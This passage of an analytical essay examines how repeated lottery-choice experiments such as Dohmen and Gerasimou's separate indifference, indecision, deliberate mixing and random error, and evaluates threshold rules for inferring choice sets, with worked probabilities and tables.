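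A small improvement to D can distinguish this person from someone who is indifferent. If 10 pence is added to every prize in D, someone who valued A1 and D exactly equally should choose the improved D every time. The undecided person may keep switching, because A1 is still better under √x (3.24 against 3.21). The improved D is better under both functions only when the bonus reaches about 21 pence.

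Ok and Tserenjigmid use the same idea to define indifference for people with incomplete preferences. A person is indifferent between two options only if they rank both the same way against every third option. In their example, someone chooses evenly between x and y and evenly between x and z, but always takes y over z. By this definition, the person is not indifferent between x and y or between x and z. If y is z plus 10 pence, the example is the small-improvement test.

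Dohmen and Gerasimou could have run such a test with their own lotteries by adding the menu {A2, B2}, which was not among their 15. A1 is an improved version of A2, so someone who switches between A1 and B2 because they like them equally must always choose B2 over A2, while an undecided person may still switch between A2 and B2. Choosing A2 would not have proved that someone was undecided, though, since a person who chooses with a lot of noise would also sometimes take it.

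### Who deferred, and where

The experiment did let subjects defer. In the first round, 50 subjects deferred at least once, followed by 46, 47, 48 and 46 in the next four rounds, which is 15% to 16% of the sample each time. Each menu appeared 1,540 times in total, and deferrals were concentrated in two of the nine pairs.

| Pair | Deferrals | Share of showings |
|---|---|---|
| {C1, C2} | 192 | 12.5% |
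| {B1, B2} | 59 | 3.8% |
| {B2, D} | 26 | 1.7% |
| {D, B1} | 19 | 1.2% |
| {A2, D} | 19 | 1.2% |
| {A1, B1} | 16 | 1.0% |
| {A1, B2} | 16 | 1.0% |
| {A1, D} | 13 | 0.8% |
| {A1, A2} | 13 | 0.8% |

Three of the four pairs that Dohmen and Gerasimou took to be unranked top the list, as they had predicted. Dohmen and Gerasimou suggest that the stable share of subjects who defer supports what Amartya Sen called assertive incompleteness, in which a person holds that two options cannot be ranked, as opposed to tentative incompleteness, which more thought or information might remove.

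The pair {C1, C2} is a poor example of options that cannot be ranked, because C1 is a safer version of C2 with the same mean. The pair also differs from {B1, B2} only in scale, so in the multi-utility model anyone who is undecided in one pair is undecided in the other. Yet subjects deferred three times as often in {C1, C2} as in {B1, B2}, so conflicting attitudes to risk cannot explain the extra deferrals.

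Dohmen and Gerasimou acknowledge that the low stakes and complicated probabilities of C1 and C2 may have put subjects off. The lotteries are worth only 6 on average, and their probabilities include .625 and .175. But low stakes alone are a better reason to pick blindly than to defer. For someone with the utility function √x, C1 is worth only about 7 pence more than C2, while deferring costs 50 pence if the menu is drawn for payment. Clicking on either lottery is also as quick as clicking on the deferral button.

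Complexity is a better explanation. A subject who has not worked out how C1 and C2 compare does not know that only 7 pence is at stake. Deferring lets them put off the comparison until they know whether this menu counts, and the chance that it does is only 1 in 75. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, raise this objection to deferral experiments generally. Subjects may defer because they cannot rank the options, but also because learning takes effort, their preferences are unstable or they value flexibility.

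The share stayed at 15% to 16%, but the subjects who deferred changed somewhat between rounds. Over the whole experiment, 82 subjects deferred at least once, many more than in any single round. But 20 subjects deferred every time they saw {C1, C2}, accounting for 100 of the 192 deferrals from that menu. They may have found the lotteries impossible to compare, or they may have decided early on to skip that menu and seen no reason to reconsider.

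Conscious indecision probably explains few of the changes in choice between A1, D and B1. In each of these pairs, between 69 and 75 subjects reversed their choice from the first round to the last, but over all five rounds subjects deferred only 13 to 19 times per pair, no more than for the two pairs with a first-order dominant lottery. Almost everyone who had reversed could also name the lottery they now preferred. Some may still have been undecided but picked a lottery to avoid paying the fee.

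### Differences too small to notice

Duffy and Smith recount an example that the psychologist Duncan Luce gave in 1956. An experimenter sets out a long row of cups of coffee, with no sugar in the first, one gram in the second, two in the third and so on. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, but anyone can tell the first from the last. If we treat each failure to notice a difference as a tie, transitivity would make the first cup equal to the last.

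Luce's model is like Dziewulski's but uses the same threshold δ for every option, so a person prefers x to y only if U(x) − U(y) is greater than δ. Suppose someone with the utility function √x chooses arbitrarily whenever the difference is below the threshold. Their result in the merged analysis depends on how small a utility difference they can perceive.

| Threshold | Pairs in which they switch | Result for A1, D and B1 |
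|---|---|---|
| Below .09 | None | Passes as risk averse |
| .09 to .19 | {A1, D} | Fails stable attitudes |
| .19 to .28 | {A1, D} and {D, B1} | Fails stable attitudes and transitivity |
| Above .28 | All three | Passes as risk neutral |

The table assumes enough repetitions for every switch to show up. All four people have the same tastes. A test that requires transitive ties rejects the two with middling perception and accepts the one with the poorest perception as a risk-neutral expected-utility maximizer.

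A fairer test would require only strict preferences to be transitive. Someone who always takes A1 over B1 but switches in the other two pairs would then pass. But someone who always takes A1 over D and D over B1, yet switches between A1 and B1, would still fail, because two noticeable differences in the same direction add up to a larger one. The multi-utility model also allows the first pattern and rules out the second. The 152 subjects who violated transitivity in the merged data may include people of both kinds.

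It takes more than one improvement to distinguish a threshold from indecision. Ok and Tserenjigmid's example fits a threshold just as well if the utility of x is roughly midway between those of y and z. But suppose a person notices that x₃ is better than x₂ and that x₂ is better than x₁. Under a fixed threshold δ, each of these differences in utility exceeds δ, so x₃ and x₁ differ by more than 2δ and no option can be within δ of both. If the person switches between w and x₁ and between w and x₃, they do not have a fixed threshold, but may be undecided about how w compares with the rest.

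Real perception has no sharp threshold either. Duffy and Smith asked 113 subjects to choose the longer of two lines and paid them 33 cents more for each extra pixel of length. The longer line was always 240 pixels, and each subject saw every pair five times in a forced-choice treatment. Subjects picked the longer line 49.7% of the time when the difference was one pixel, 69% when it was five and 99% when it was thirty. In a second treatment, they could also let the computer toss a coin. In 518 cases, a subject asked for the coin at least once in five showings of the same pair, but in only three of those cases did so all five times, which suggests that people who cannot see a difference on one occasion may think they see it on the next.

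### Why expected utility never favours a mixture

A person who wants to mix has a strict preference, but for something that is not on the menu. Expected utility rules this out. If a device gives lottery p with probability α and lottery q otherwise, the expected utility of the combination is

U(αp + (1 − α)q) = αU(p) + (1 − α)U(q).

The expected utility of a mixture of p and q is a weighted average of U(p) and U(q), so it cannot exceed both. For example, D gives a two-thirds chance of A1 and a one-third chance of B1. With the utility function √x, its expected utility is two-thirds of 3.24 plus one-third of 2.96, or 3.15. If A1 and B1 are equally good, so is every mixture of them, and the person may mix but gains nothing by it.

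Other theories allow a person to strictly prefer a mixture of two lotteries to either one. In cautious expected utility, which Adeney describes, a person has several utility functions. Each function implies a sure amount that is as good as the lottery, and the person values the lottery at the lowest of these amounts. Suppose lottery p is worth 8 under one function and 12 under another, while lottery q is worth 12 under the first and 8 under the second. The person values both at 8. A half-and-half mixture is worth more than 8 under each function, so they strictly prefer it. Economists call such preferences convex.

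Subjects can create a mixture through repeated choices when the experimenters pay for only one of them. If a subject takes A1 from {A1, B1} three times and B1 twice, and the experimenters draw one of these five decisions for payment, the subject has a 60% chance of playing A1 and a 40% chance of playing B1. A person whose favourite mixture is D would choose D every time from {A1, D} and {D, B1}, but take A1 about two-thirds of the time from {A1, B1}. Merging the rounds would place D above a tie between A1 and B1, which is a legitimate ordinal ranking but fails the test of stable attitudes. A risk-neutral person has no reason to stick to one lottery in any of the three pairs.

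### Experiments on deliberate mixing

In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2015; journal version 2017), Agranov and Ortoleva repeated questions in two ways to find out whether people switch on purpose. Some repetitions were far apart, as in earlier experiments. Others came three in a row, and subjects knew in advance that the question would repeat. According to Adeney, 90% of subjects chose different lotteries when the repetitions were far apart, and 71% did when they were consecutive.

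Forgetting cannot explain the 71%, and it seems unlikely that so many people's tastes changed within a few moments. Indifference could explain it, since an indifferent person loses nothing by alternating. *Beyond Noise* (Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli, 2025) replicated the persistent switching and found that neither task difficulty nor cognitive load explained it. Switching was instead related to conflicts between salient features, such as the probabilities of the extreme prizes. A1 and D conflict in this way, because A1 has the smaller chance of paying nothing and D the larger chance of paying 20.

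In *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals*, Shi, Qiu and colleagues (2024) had subjects compare a bet with a series of alternatives, such as sure amounts of money. Subjects could either pay 0.10 yuan to choose an option or let a computer choose at random for free. Someone with a clear preference at that moment should pay, even if their preference would change a minute later. Most subjects used the free randomization in ways that Shi and colleagues interpret as conscious. Exact indifference would explain only a narrow range of these cases. Choosing the better option instead of randomizing gains half the difference in value on average, so someone who knows what the bet is worth to them should randomize only when the sure amount is within about 0.20 yuan of that value.

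In *Revealing a preference for mixtures*, Feldman and Rehbeck (2022) let 144 students mix two lotteries themselves in 79 tasks. The lotteries had prizes of $2, $10 and $30. Students moved a slider between the two, and a pie chart showed the resulting lottery. They chose a mixture 44.6% of the time, and 136 of them did so at least once.

Indifference cannot explain most of this mixing. An expected-utility maximizer's indifference curves are parallel straight lines in Machina's triangle, so such a person can be indifferent along lines of only one slope. But 131 students chose mixtures on lines with different slopes, and only one student's choices fit expected utility. The students were not moving the slider at random either, since 141 of them came closer to maximizing some ranking than 95% of simulated random choosers.

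Afterwards, the students chose three times in a row from each of two of the pairs, using a slider that they could now move only to one end or the other. Students tended to choose a lottery more often if they had earlier given it more weight on the slider (the correlation was .42 for one pair and .33 for the other). Feldman and Rehbeck take this as suggestive evidence that people switch to get a mixture they like. But a student might also use both the slider and the repeated choices to express how strongly they favour one lottery, without wanting the mixture itself.

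### Do people want the mixtures they make?

Adeney tested this by offering people their own mixtures. The 900 online participants first combined pairs of lotteries, using a slider in two of the three treatments and making ten choices from the same pair in the third. They then divided their weight between the mixture they had made and one of the original lotteries. Someone who made the mixture because they liked it best should put all their weight on it. Someone who preferred one lottery, but gave it only 70% of the weight because their choices were noisy, should favour that lottery over the mixture.

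| | Basic slider | Ten choices | Slider with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit a strict taste for the mixture | 14.8% | 11.4% | 23.7% |
| Fit noisy choice | 75.7% | 78.4% | 75.7% |

The percentages cover the cases in which people made a genuine mixture and answered both parts, and some cases fit both explanations. If people had chosen their second weights at random, 18.2% of cases would have fit a taste for the mixture. Few people therefore seem to have wanted the mixtures they had made. The result is less clear in the last column, where Adeney told participants that one lottery in each question would be one they had specified earlier or one the computer had chosen for them. Some people in the other treatments may not have recognized their mixtures. Participants also gave less weight to lotteries with more possible prizes. A mixture usually has more possible prizes than the lotteries it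 combines, so this tendency could hide a taste for mixing.

The support for noisy choice is weaker than the 75.7% suggests. When someone had split the weight evenly in the first part, Adeney counted any answer in the second part as consistent with noisy choice. These cases make up about 40% of the consistent cases in the basic slider treatment. Without them, about 65% of cases are consistent with noisy choice, compared with 55% for random answers.

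Adeney also let people skip a question and accept an undisclosed mixture that the computer had drawn at random. They skipped 8.7% of the questions in the first part of the basic slider treatment. If they skipped because they could not compare two lotteries, they should also have been unable to compare one of them with a mixture of the two, but they answered 76% of those follow-up questions. Adeney concludes that indecision explains little of the mixing, but notes that skipping probably understates indecision because people tend to prefer answering a question to leaving it blank.

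### Separating ties, hedges and indecision

Halevy and colleagues designed a mechanism that can detect incomplete preferences without asking people whether they are undecided. A subject sees two shapes and can bet on the left or the right one being larger. A correct bet wins a fixed prize. For each bet, the subject reports what chance of winning the same prize would be just as good, as either a single number or an interval. The computer then draws a chance of winning at random. If the drawn chance is above the interval, the subject gets a lottery with that chance, and if it is below, the subject gets the bet. If it is inside the interval, the subject gets one or the other with equal probability. In a third question, the subject chooses one of the two bets or mixes them.

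An expected-utility maximizer gives a single number for each bet, and the two numbers add up to one. This person mixes the bets only when indifferent between them, which means both numbers are .5. Someone who dislikes not knowing the odds may strictly prefer an even mixture of the two bets, because it wins half the time whichever shape is larger. In maxmin expected utility, a standard model of such caution, this person still gives a single number for each bet, but the two may add up to less than one.

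Hedging could also explain some intervals, but not all. Suppose a subject reports .45 to .55 for both bets. Then they think an even mixture of the left bet and a 54% lottery is at least as good as the 54% lottery alone, and likewise for the right bet. If their preferences are complete and convex, an even combination of these two mixtures must also be at least as good as the 54% lottery. But exactly one of the bets wins, so the combination's chance of winning is half of .54 plus half of .5, or 52%. Anyone who wants the prize prefers a 54% chance to a 52% chance, so hedging cannot explain these intervals, and Halevy and colleagues infer that such a subject cannot rank the options.

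Halevy and colleagues found that many of their subjects' choices fit expected utility. The rest were almost always inconsistent with the common models of caution, and often with any complete and convex preferences. Subjects tended to take longer when they reported intervals, which suggests that they were not answering carelessly. Halevy and colleagues conclude that people randomize for three reasons: indifference, hedging and incomplete preferences.

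Their subjects were unsure which shape was larger, not which prize they wanted or how much risk to take. Dohmen and Gerasimou's subjects knew every probability, so any indecision was about their own attitude to risk or what the probabilities implied. Nobody can bet on whether A1 suits them better than D, so the mechanism would need a different way to check answers before it could separate the same three reasons in Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment.

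## Whether a risk-neutral person can be told from a careless or random one

Someone who switches between A1 and D may be risk neutral and tossing a coin, may prefer A1 but slip now and then, or may be clicking without looking. Three idealized people show how well the tests separate these cases:

- The neutral person ranks lotteries by their means and, when several tie for best, picks each of them with equal probability.
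- The careless person is strictly risk averse but takes the wrong lottery from a pair 5% of the time.
- The random person picks every lottery in a menu with equal probability.

All three choose afresh each time and never defer. The pass rates below follow by arithmetic from these assumptions and the definitions of Dohmen and Gerasimou's tests, and are not their own figures.

### Pass rates on the pairs

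In a single round, the risk-neutral person and the random person each have a 25% chance of passing the test of stable attitudes with strict preferences. The careless person has an 86% chance (.95³ + .05³).

Merging five rounds reverses the order, so the risk-neutral person passes more often than the careless one. The risk-neutral person picks the same lottery from a pair all five times with probability 1/16, so both lotteries appear in all three merged choices with probability (15/16)³, or 82%. The careless person passes 47% of the time. They have a 46% chance (.95¹⁵) of making no slip in 15 choices and passing as risk averse, and a 1% chance of slipping at least once in every pair and passing as risk neutral.

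| Test | Neutral | Careless | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable attitudes, one round | 25% | 86% | 25% |
| Stable attitudes, five rounds merged | 82% | 47% | 82% |
| Independence, five rounds merged | 88% | 65% | 88% |
| First-order dominance, five rounds merged | 100% | 60% | 0.1% |

The neutral and random columns differ only in the last row. In every pair with equal means, these two people have the same choice probabilities. The random person fails only when one lottery first-order dominates the other, because passing then requires picking the dominant one all ten times.

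The test of ordinal utility also rejects most random people after five rounds, but only because there are so few rounds. A random person who chooses every lottery in every menu at least once looks indifferent between all seven lotteries. This happens about 0.4% of the time in five rounds and becomes almost certain as the number of rounds grows. In a long enough experiment, a random person fails only the first-order dominance condition.

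Suppose a careless person takes the plainly best lottery wherever there is one, which is A1 or D in the five menus with unequal means, and picks at random from the other ten. This person has the same choice probabilities as the risk-neutral person in all 15 menus. No number of repetitions can separate them, even though the risk-neutral person has worked out that the lotteries in those ten menus have the same mean and the careless person has given up on comparing them.

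To tell a risk-neutral person from someone choosing at random, an experimenter needs menus in which the means differ but the better lottery is not obvious. Dohmen and Gerasimou's lotteries could form two such menus, {A2, B1} and {A2, B2}, though their experiment included neither. A2 has a mean of 11, B1 and B2 each have a mean of 12, and neither B1 nor B2 dominates A2. A risk-neutral person would always choose B1 from the first menu and B2 from the second. If the menus were shown ten times in total, someone choosing at random would make all ten of these choices with probability 1/1,024.

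### How rarely the full design reveals neutrality

The neutral person has ties to display in ten menus: the seven pairs with equal means, {A1, B1, B2}, {B1, B2, D} and {A1, B1, B2, D}. The neutral person shows both lotteries in a pair with probability 15/16. In five draws from three lotteries, all three turn up with probability 150/243, or 62%, and in five draws from four, all four turn up with probability 240/1,024, or 23%. The probability of displaying every tie is

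(15/16)⁷ × (150/243)² × (240/1,024) ≈ .057.

So even a risk-neutral subject who never made a mistake would have had about a 6% chance of being identified as risk-neutral. The largest menu lowers this chance the most. If the analysis allowed one menu with a missing lottery, the chance would rise to 34%.

Dohmen and Gerasimou reason that the merged analysis would detect risk neutrality as indifference in every ranked pair, and it found only one such expected-utility maximizer. They therefore suggest that violations of stable risk attitudes reflect attitudes that depend on context, even when choices are not framed as gains and losses. They see room for theories in which similar lotteries trigger reversals in risk attitudes while people still respect first-order dominance and maximize an ordinal ranking.

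With a detection rate of 6%, about 18 neutral subjects would produce a count of one on average, but even with 60 there would be a one-in-seven chance of recognizing at most one. Circular choices limit the number better. A neutral subject who decides by coin toss would choose in a circle among A1, D and B2 in a quarter of all rounds, or 1.25 times over the experiment on average. All 308 subjects together did so 79 times. Even if nobody else ever chose in a circle, about 63 neutral subjects would be enough to account for all of these cases.

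The limit of about 60 partly supports Dohmen and Gerasimou. If 60 risk-neutral people chose by tossing a fair coin, about 11 would fail the merged test of stable attitudes, but 130 subjects failed it. Such people therefore account for few of the failures. The rest may not all reflect context-dependent attitudes, because careless people fail the same test more than half the time.

Much also depends on the assumption that an indifferent person chooses each lottery half the time. They may instead have a habit, such as taking the safer lottery 80% of the time. A risk-neutral person with this habit passes the merged test as risk neutral only 30% of the time and fails it 66% of the time. They also choose in a circle less often, so the limit rises to about 99 people, who would produce about 65 of the 130 failures. In the equal-mean pairs, they choose exactly like a risk-averse person who slips 20%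 of the time, so choice frequencies from these pairs cannot distinguish a habit from slips, however many times the experimenter repeats them.

### Merging only two rounds

Early errors could hide a risk-neutral subject, who might choose A2 over A1 once while still learning the task and so fail the five-round test, despite choosing consistently afterwards. To look for such people, Dohmen and Gerasimou merged the first two rounds and, separately, the last two. They found 86 ordinal-utility maximizers in the first two rounds, 29 of them with ties, and 135 in the last two, 27 of them with ties. They found no risk-neutral subjects in either analysis.

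But nobody with a linear utility function could have passed the test. It requires a risk-neutral person to choose every lottery tied for best, and in each of three menus there are three or four of these. With only two rounds, a person can choose at most two different lotteries from each menu.

Some people could still have earned the label, because among expected-utility maximizers it depends only on the three pairs of the stable-attitudes test. Someone whose utilities for 0, 9, 10, 20 and 24 are 0, 9, 10, 20 and 30 is indifferent between A1, D and B1 but prefers B2 to all of them. This person takes B2 from all three of the larger menus on which the neutral person fails, so two draws per menu are enough. If they settled ties with fair coins, they would earn the label one time in eight. Two rounds could therefore have given the label only to people who are not risk neutral.

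More rounds would help the neutral person but hurt the careless one.

| Rounds merged | Neutral person recognized from all 15 menus | Careless person passes the three pairs as risk averse | Careless person passes the three pairs as risk neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 74% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 6% | 46% | 1% |
| 10 | 69% | 21% | 6% |
| 20 | 99% | 5% | 26% |

After 20 rounds, an analyst who merges all the choices is five times as likely to call the careless person risk neutral as risk averse. This is because the merging rule treats an option chosen once in 20 rounds the same as one chosen ten times.

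### Threshold rules

The obvious remedy is to ignore lotteries that a subject chooses only rarely. Peter Fishburn studied a rule of this kind in 1978, and Balakrishnan, Ok and Ortoleva (2021), in *Inferential Choice Theory*, developed it into a method for inferring choice sets from repeated choices. Let P(x, S) be the probability that a person chooses x from the menu S, and fix a number λ between 0 and 1. Then x counts as one of the person's choices if

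P(x, S) ≥ λ × (the probability of the most frequently chosen item in S).

With λ = 1, only the most frequent choice and any that tie with it count. As λ falls, rarer choices count too, and at λ = 0 the rule becomes plain merging, where any choice with a positive probability counts. In a pair, an item must have a probability of at least λ/(1 + λ) to count, which is one-third when λ is 1/2.

Balakrishnan and colleagues show that four conditions single out this family of rules. The inferred set for a menu may depend only on the choice probabilities in that menu. If an item counts in one pair, an item with at least as high a probability in another pair must also count. A continuity condition rules out sudden jumps in pairs. The last condition ties larger menus to pairs through the ratio of an item's choice probability to the favourite's. Suppose someone chooses x from a large menu 20% of the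 time and the favourite, y, 60% of the time, and chooses x over y 25% of the time when only those two are available. The ratio is one to three in both menus, so x must count in both or in neither. The conditions do not determine λ, so the analyst must choose it and should set it higher when mistakes are likely.

With λ = 1/2 and five showings of a pair, a 4–1 split counts as a strict preference and a 3–2 split as a tie. The careless person now passes as risk averse unless they slip at least twice in the same pair. They have a .977 chance of slipping at most once in five choices, and so a .977³ = .93 chance of passing in all three pairs. To pass as risk neutral, the neutral person needs a 3–2 split in all three pairs, and the probability of that is (20/32)³, or 24%.

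| Rule applied to five choices from each pair | Careless person passes as risk averse | Neutral person passes as risk neutral | Neutral person passes as risk averse or risk seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any choice counts (λ up to 1/4) | 46% | 82% | under 0.1% |
| 3–2 is a tie, 4–1 is strict (λ above 1/4, up to 2/3) | 93% | 24% | 1% |
| Majority (λ above 2/3) | 99.7% | 0% | 25% |

No value of λ works well for both people. A majority rule cannot produce a tie from an odd number of choices, so it cannot detect risk neutrality in pairs. Setting λ at 1/2 also means that the full design almost never identifies risk-neutral people, who would show every tie in all 15 menus about once in 800 attempts, compared with once in 18 under plain merging.

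### Allowing for small samples

Five choices are too few to estimate a probability reliably, so Balakrishnan and colleagues add a statistical test. They start from the hypothesis that an item meets the threshold and drop it only if the person chose it so rarely that the test rejects this hypothesis, usually at the 5% level. For pairs, this guarantees at least a 90% chance that the inferred set contains every item that truly meets the threshold.

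In an experiment with five rounds, the correction removes the threshold's effect. Even with λ = 1, the most demanding value, an item in a pair meets the threshold if its true probability of being chosen is at least one-half. A person who chooses it exactly half the time will choose it at most once in five rounds with probability 6/32, or 19%. That probability is too high to reject the hypothesis that the item meets the threshold, so an item chosen only once stays. Balakrishnan and colleagues point out that with six or fewer repetitions, every item chosen even once counts, whatever the value of λ. For pairs, the merging that Dohmen and Gerasimou describe as imposing no threshold therefore gives the same answer as the statistical rule would.

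With 20 rounds, the rules do separate the careless person from the neutral one.

| Rule applied to 20 choices from each pair | Careless person passes as risk averse | Neutral person passes as risk neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Any choice counts | 5% | over 99% |
| λ = 1/2, no statistical test | over 99% | 69% |
| λ = 1/2, tested at 5% | 79% | over 99% |
| λ = 1, tested at 5% | over 99% | 88% |

The last rule drops a lottery if the person chose it five times or fewer out of 20. Showing each of the three pairs 20 times would take 60 decisions, fewer than the 75 in the experiment.

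All of this assumes that a person's choice probabilities stay the same, but in Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment errors became rarer with practice. The rules also ignore the order of the choices. Someone who takes D twice and then A1 three times has the same 3–2 split as someone who alternates, although the first person looks more like a learner. If someone choosing by fair coin took D twice in five choices, those two would come first only one time in ten.

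### Tversky's gambles

Balakrishnan and colleagues applied their method to Amos Tversky's 1969 experiment on intransitive preferences, in which eight subjects chose 20 times from each pair of five gambles. The first gamble paid 5 with probability 7/24. Each of the others raised the probability of winning by 1/24 and lowered the prize by 0.25, so the last paid 4 with probability 11/24. Tversky expected people to compare neighbouring gambles by their prizes, because their probabilities were similar, but distant gambles by their probabilities, which can produce a cycle. He found statistically significant cycles in the majority choices of five subjects, although later researchers disputed his statistics.

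Balakrishnan and colleagues pooled these subjects with 18 from a 2011 replication by Michel Regenwetter and colleagues. They inferred a choice set for every pair and checked whether each of the 26 people satisfied the weak axiom of revealed preference.

| λ | Dropped if chosen at most | Satisfy the weak axiom |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 times in 20 | 57.7% |
| .3 | 1 time | 53.8% |
| .5 | 2 times | 46.2% |
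| .7 | 4 times | 38.5% |
| 1 | 5 times | 30.8% |

In these data, counting more choices as genuine makes more people look rational, but the method does not guarantee this. The choice of λ can change the verdict on a particular person as well as the overall share. One subject satisfied the axiom at λ = .3 and violated it at .5, and another did the reverse. The method and the older test also classify different people as irrational. At λ = 0, 38.5% of the subjects had cycles in their majority choices but satisfied the weak axiom, and 26.9% violated it but had no such cycles.

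Risk neutrality cannot explain the ties in Tversky's original gambles. The gambles' means rise steadily from 1.46 for the first to 1.83 for the last, and each gamble second-order dominates all those before it. Given any two of them, a risk-neutral or risk-averse person would always choose the gamble with the higher chance of winning. A subject who truly regarded two of them as equal would have to like risk to some degree. Whether an inferred tie is evidence for or against risk neutrality therefore depends on the means of the gambles in the experiment.

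Choices inferred from larger menus can be inconsistent with those inferred from pairs. In a 1972 experiment, Tversky showed eight subjects menus of three items 30 times and pairs 20 times. Given three gambles x, y and z, one subject chose x twice, y 13 times and z 15 times. Given only x and z, the subject chose x seven times in 20. Using λ = .6 and the statistical test, Balakrishnan and colleagues infer that x is as good as z in the pair but not in the larger menu, which violates the weak axiom. This was the only violation for gambles among the eight subjects. Two subjects violated the axiom when judging which pattern had the most dots, and two when choosing the most promising college applicant.

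### Counting choices instead of passing or failing

The neutral and careless people are easy to tell apart with Dohmen and Gerasimou's data. Each subject made 15 choices in total from {A1, D}, {D, B1} and {A1, B1}. On average, the neutral person takes the safer lottery 7.5 times and the careless person takes it 14.25 times. If we call everyone with at least 12 safe choices risk averse, we misclassify the neutral person 1.8% of the time and the careless person 0.5% of the time.

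A count works less well for people who make more mistakes when lotteries are close in value. The person with square-root utility and logit noise from the earlier comparison of error models takes the safer lottery 12.6 times on average, and falls below 12 about one time in five. A count also cannot separate the neutral person from the random one, since both take the safer lottery half the time. Separating them requires looking at {A1, A2} and {A2, D}. An analyst could instead compare how probable a subject's whole sequence of choices is under each description, but the result would still depend on how the analyst models ties and mistakes in each one.

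### What indifference shows about the utility function

A subject can be indifferent between A1, D, B1 and B2, and between C1 and C2, without having a linear utility function. Even unlimited repetitions of these choices, with no errors, would therefore not show that the function is linear.

Set the utility of 0 at 0 and the utility of 20 at 20, which we may do because the scale is arbitrary. Indifference between A1, D and B1 then requires u(10) = 10, and all three have an expected utility of 12. B2 pays 9 with probability .40 and 24 with probability .35, so it is equally good if

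.40 u(9) + .35 u(24) = 12.

This is one equation with two unknowns. The straight line, with u(9) = 9 and u(24) = 24, solves it, but so does u(9) = 9.5 with u(24) ≈ 23.43. For any value of u(9) between 0 and 10, some value of u(24) solves the equation and keeps the utilities increasing. The pair {C1, C2} gives the same equation.

A person with utilities 0, 9.5, 10, 20 and 23.43 would make the same choices as the neutral person in all 15 menus, so the experiment would label them risk neutral. Yet this person would avoid risk in some choices and seek it in others. They would rather have 9 for certain than a 90% chance of 10, which has the same mean, because the certain 9 has a utility of 9.5 and the gamble has an expected utility of 9. But they would turn down 10 for certain in favour of a gamble that pays 20 with probability 1/11 and 9 otherwise, which also has a mean of 10 but has an expected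 utility of about 10.45.

If a person's utility function is known to be concave, the ties do show that it is a straight line. A concave function that rises by the same amount from 0 to 10 as from 10 to 20 must be straight between 0 and 20, so u(9) is 9, and the equation then gives u(24) = 24. The same argument works for a convex function. Indifference in these menus rules out strict risk aversion and strict risk seeking over the whole range, but the person could still be risk averse over some amounts and risk seeking over others.

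The label "risk averse" needs similar care, because a strict preference for the safer lottery may be extremely weak. Suppose someone has logarithmic utility and total wealth of £20,000, and evaluates the lotteries as additions to that wealth. A1 is then worth about a fortieth of a penny more to them than D, and less than a fifth of a penny more than B2. If they always choose carefully, they pass every test as strictly risk averse, although they would give up A1 for almost any lottery of this size with a slightly higher mean. A person who compares means first and takes the safer lottery only to break ties would make the same choices. Dohmen and Gerasimou acknowledge that their lotteries vary too little in mean to test whether some subjects compare expected values first.

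One more menu would make it possible to solve the equation for u(9) and u(24). If a subject who shows all the other ties is also indifferent between 9 for certain and a 90% chance of 10, then u(9) must be 9 and u(24) must be 24. The subject's utilities for the five prizes would then lie on a straight line, though those for the amounts in between would remain unknown.

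## Whether indifference can be observed directly

An experimenter could ask people to report ties instead of inferring them from repeated choices. But someone who is indifferent between A1 and D has no reason to report a tie, because they would be just as happy naming A1 as letting a coin decide. Paying people to report ties gives them a reason, but people with a slight preference will then report ties too. Some people may also report a tie because they want the coin toss.

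### Selecting several options

In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (Gerasimou 2021), subjects could select as many options as they liked from each menu. The options were six bundles of two £10 gift cards, for shops, cafés and restaurants near the University of St Andrews. Each subject saw 50 menus once: all 15 pairs, 20 sets of three and 15 sets of four. Half the subjects had to select at least one option from every menu, and the other half could also defer. Excluding nine people who always deferred or always selected everything left 138 subjects in the forced-choice treatment and 135 in the free-choice treatment. The 138 are probably the same people as in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, so the two papers should not count as separate evidence.

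At the end, the computer drew one menu for each subject. Subjects who had selected every option in it received a random bundle and £2.40 in cash. Those who had selected only some options chose again, and received £2.40 if the new choice was one they had selected before and £1.20 if it was not. Those who had deferred made their choice then and received £2.10.

These rules work well for pairs. Selecting both bundles means accepting a random one, so nobody who prefers one of them should do it, unless they enjoy the draw. In a larger menu, a subject who selects two bundles out of three still makes the final choice between them. Suppose they prefer a to b and b to c. They lose nothing by selecting both a and b, and doing so protects the £1.20 in case they change their mind. Gerasimou acknowledges that the rules allow subjects to select inferior options, but points out that doing so takes time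 and effort. Drawing at random from whatever the subject selected would have fixed this, but it would have made the design less comparable with an earlier experiment.

| | Pairs | Menus of three | Menus of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice: selected more than one | 16.2% | 53.8% | 71.5% |
| Forced choice: selected everything | 16.2% | 6.6% | 3.2% |
| Free choice: selected more than one | 13.5% | 48.5% | 62.8% |
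| Free choice: selected everything | 13.5% | 5.2% | 2.5% |
| Free choice: deferred | 12.0% | 6.9% | 3.7% |

Multiple selections seem too common in the larger menus to reflect stable ties. The average forced-choice subject selected both bundles in 2.4 of the 15 pairs, and any two bundles appear together in four menus of three. If subjects selected two bundles together only when they would also select both from a pair, they would average at most 9.7 joint selections in the menus of three, but they averaged 13.4 (counting a selection of all three bundles as three). Perhaps they selected bundles they might want later, or ticked the better half of each list.

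Indifference still appears to be widespread. Even when it meant giving up the final choice, 71% of forced-choice subjects and 60% of free-choice subjects selected everything in at least one menu. Some of them may have been undecided rather than indifferent, since subjects selected everything more often when they could not defer (8.5% of menus against 6.9%).

### How close the selections came to a ranking

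To compare selections with a ranking, Gerasimou modified the Houtman–Maks score so that a partly correct selection counts as only part of a mistake. If C is the set a person selected and B is the set of best options under the ranking, the penalty is

1 − (number of options in both C and B) / (number of options in C or B).

If a and b tie for best, the penalty is 1/2 for selecting only a, 2/3 for selecting b and an inferior c, and 1 for selecting only c. A subject's score is the total penalty over all 50 menus under the ranking that fits best. Gerasimou counted a score of 5 or less as a close fit. Among 10,000 simulated subjects who selected at random, the lowest score was 14.9 in the forced-choice treatment and 21.0 in the free-choice treatment.

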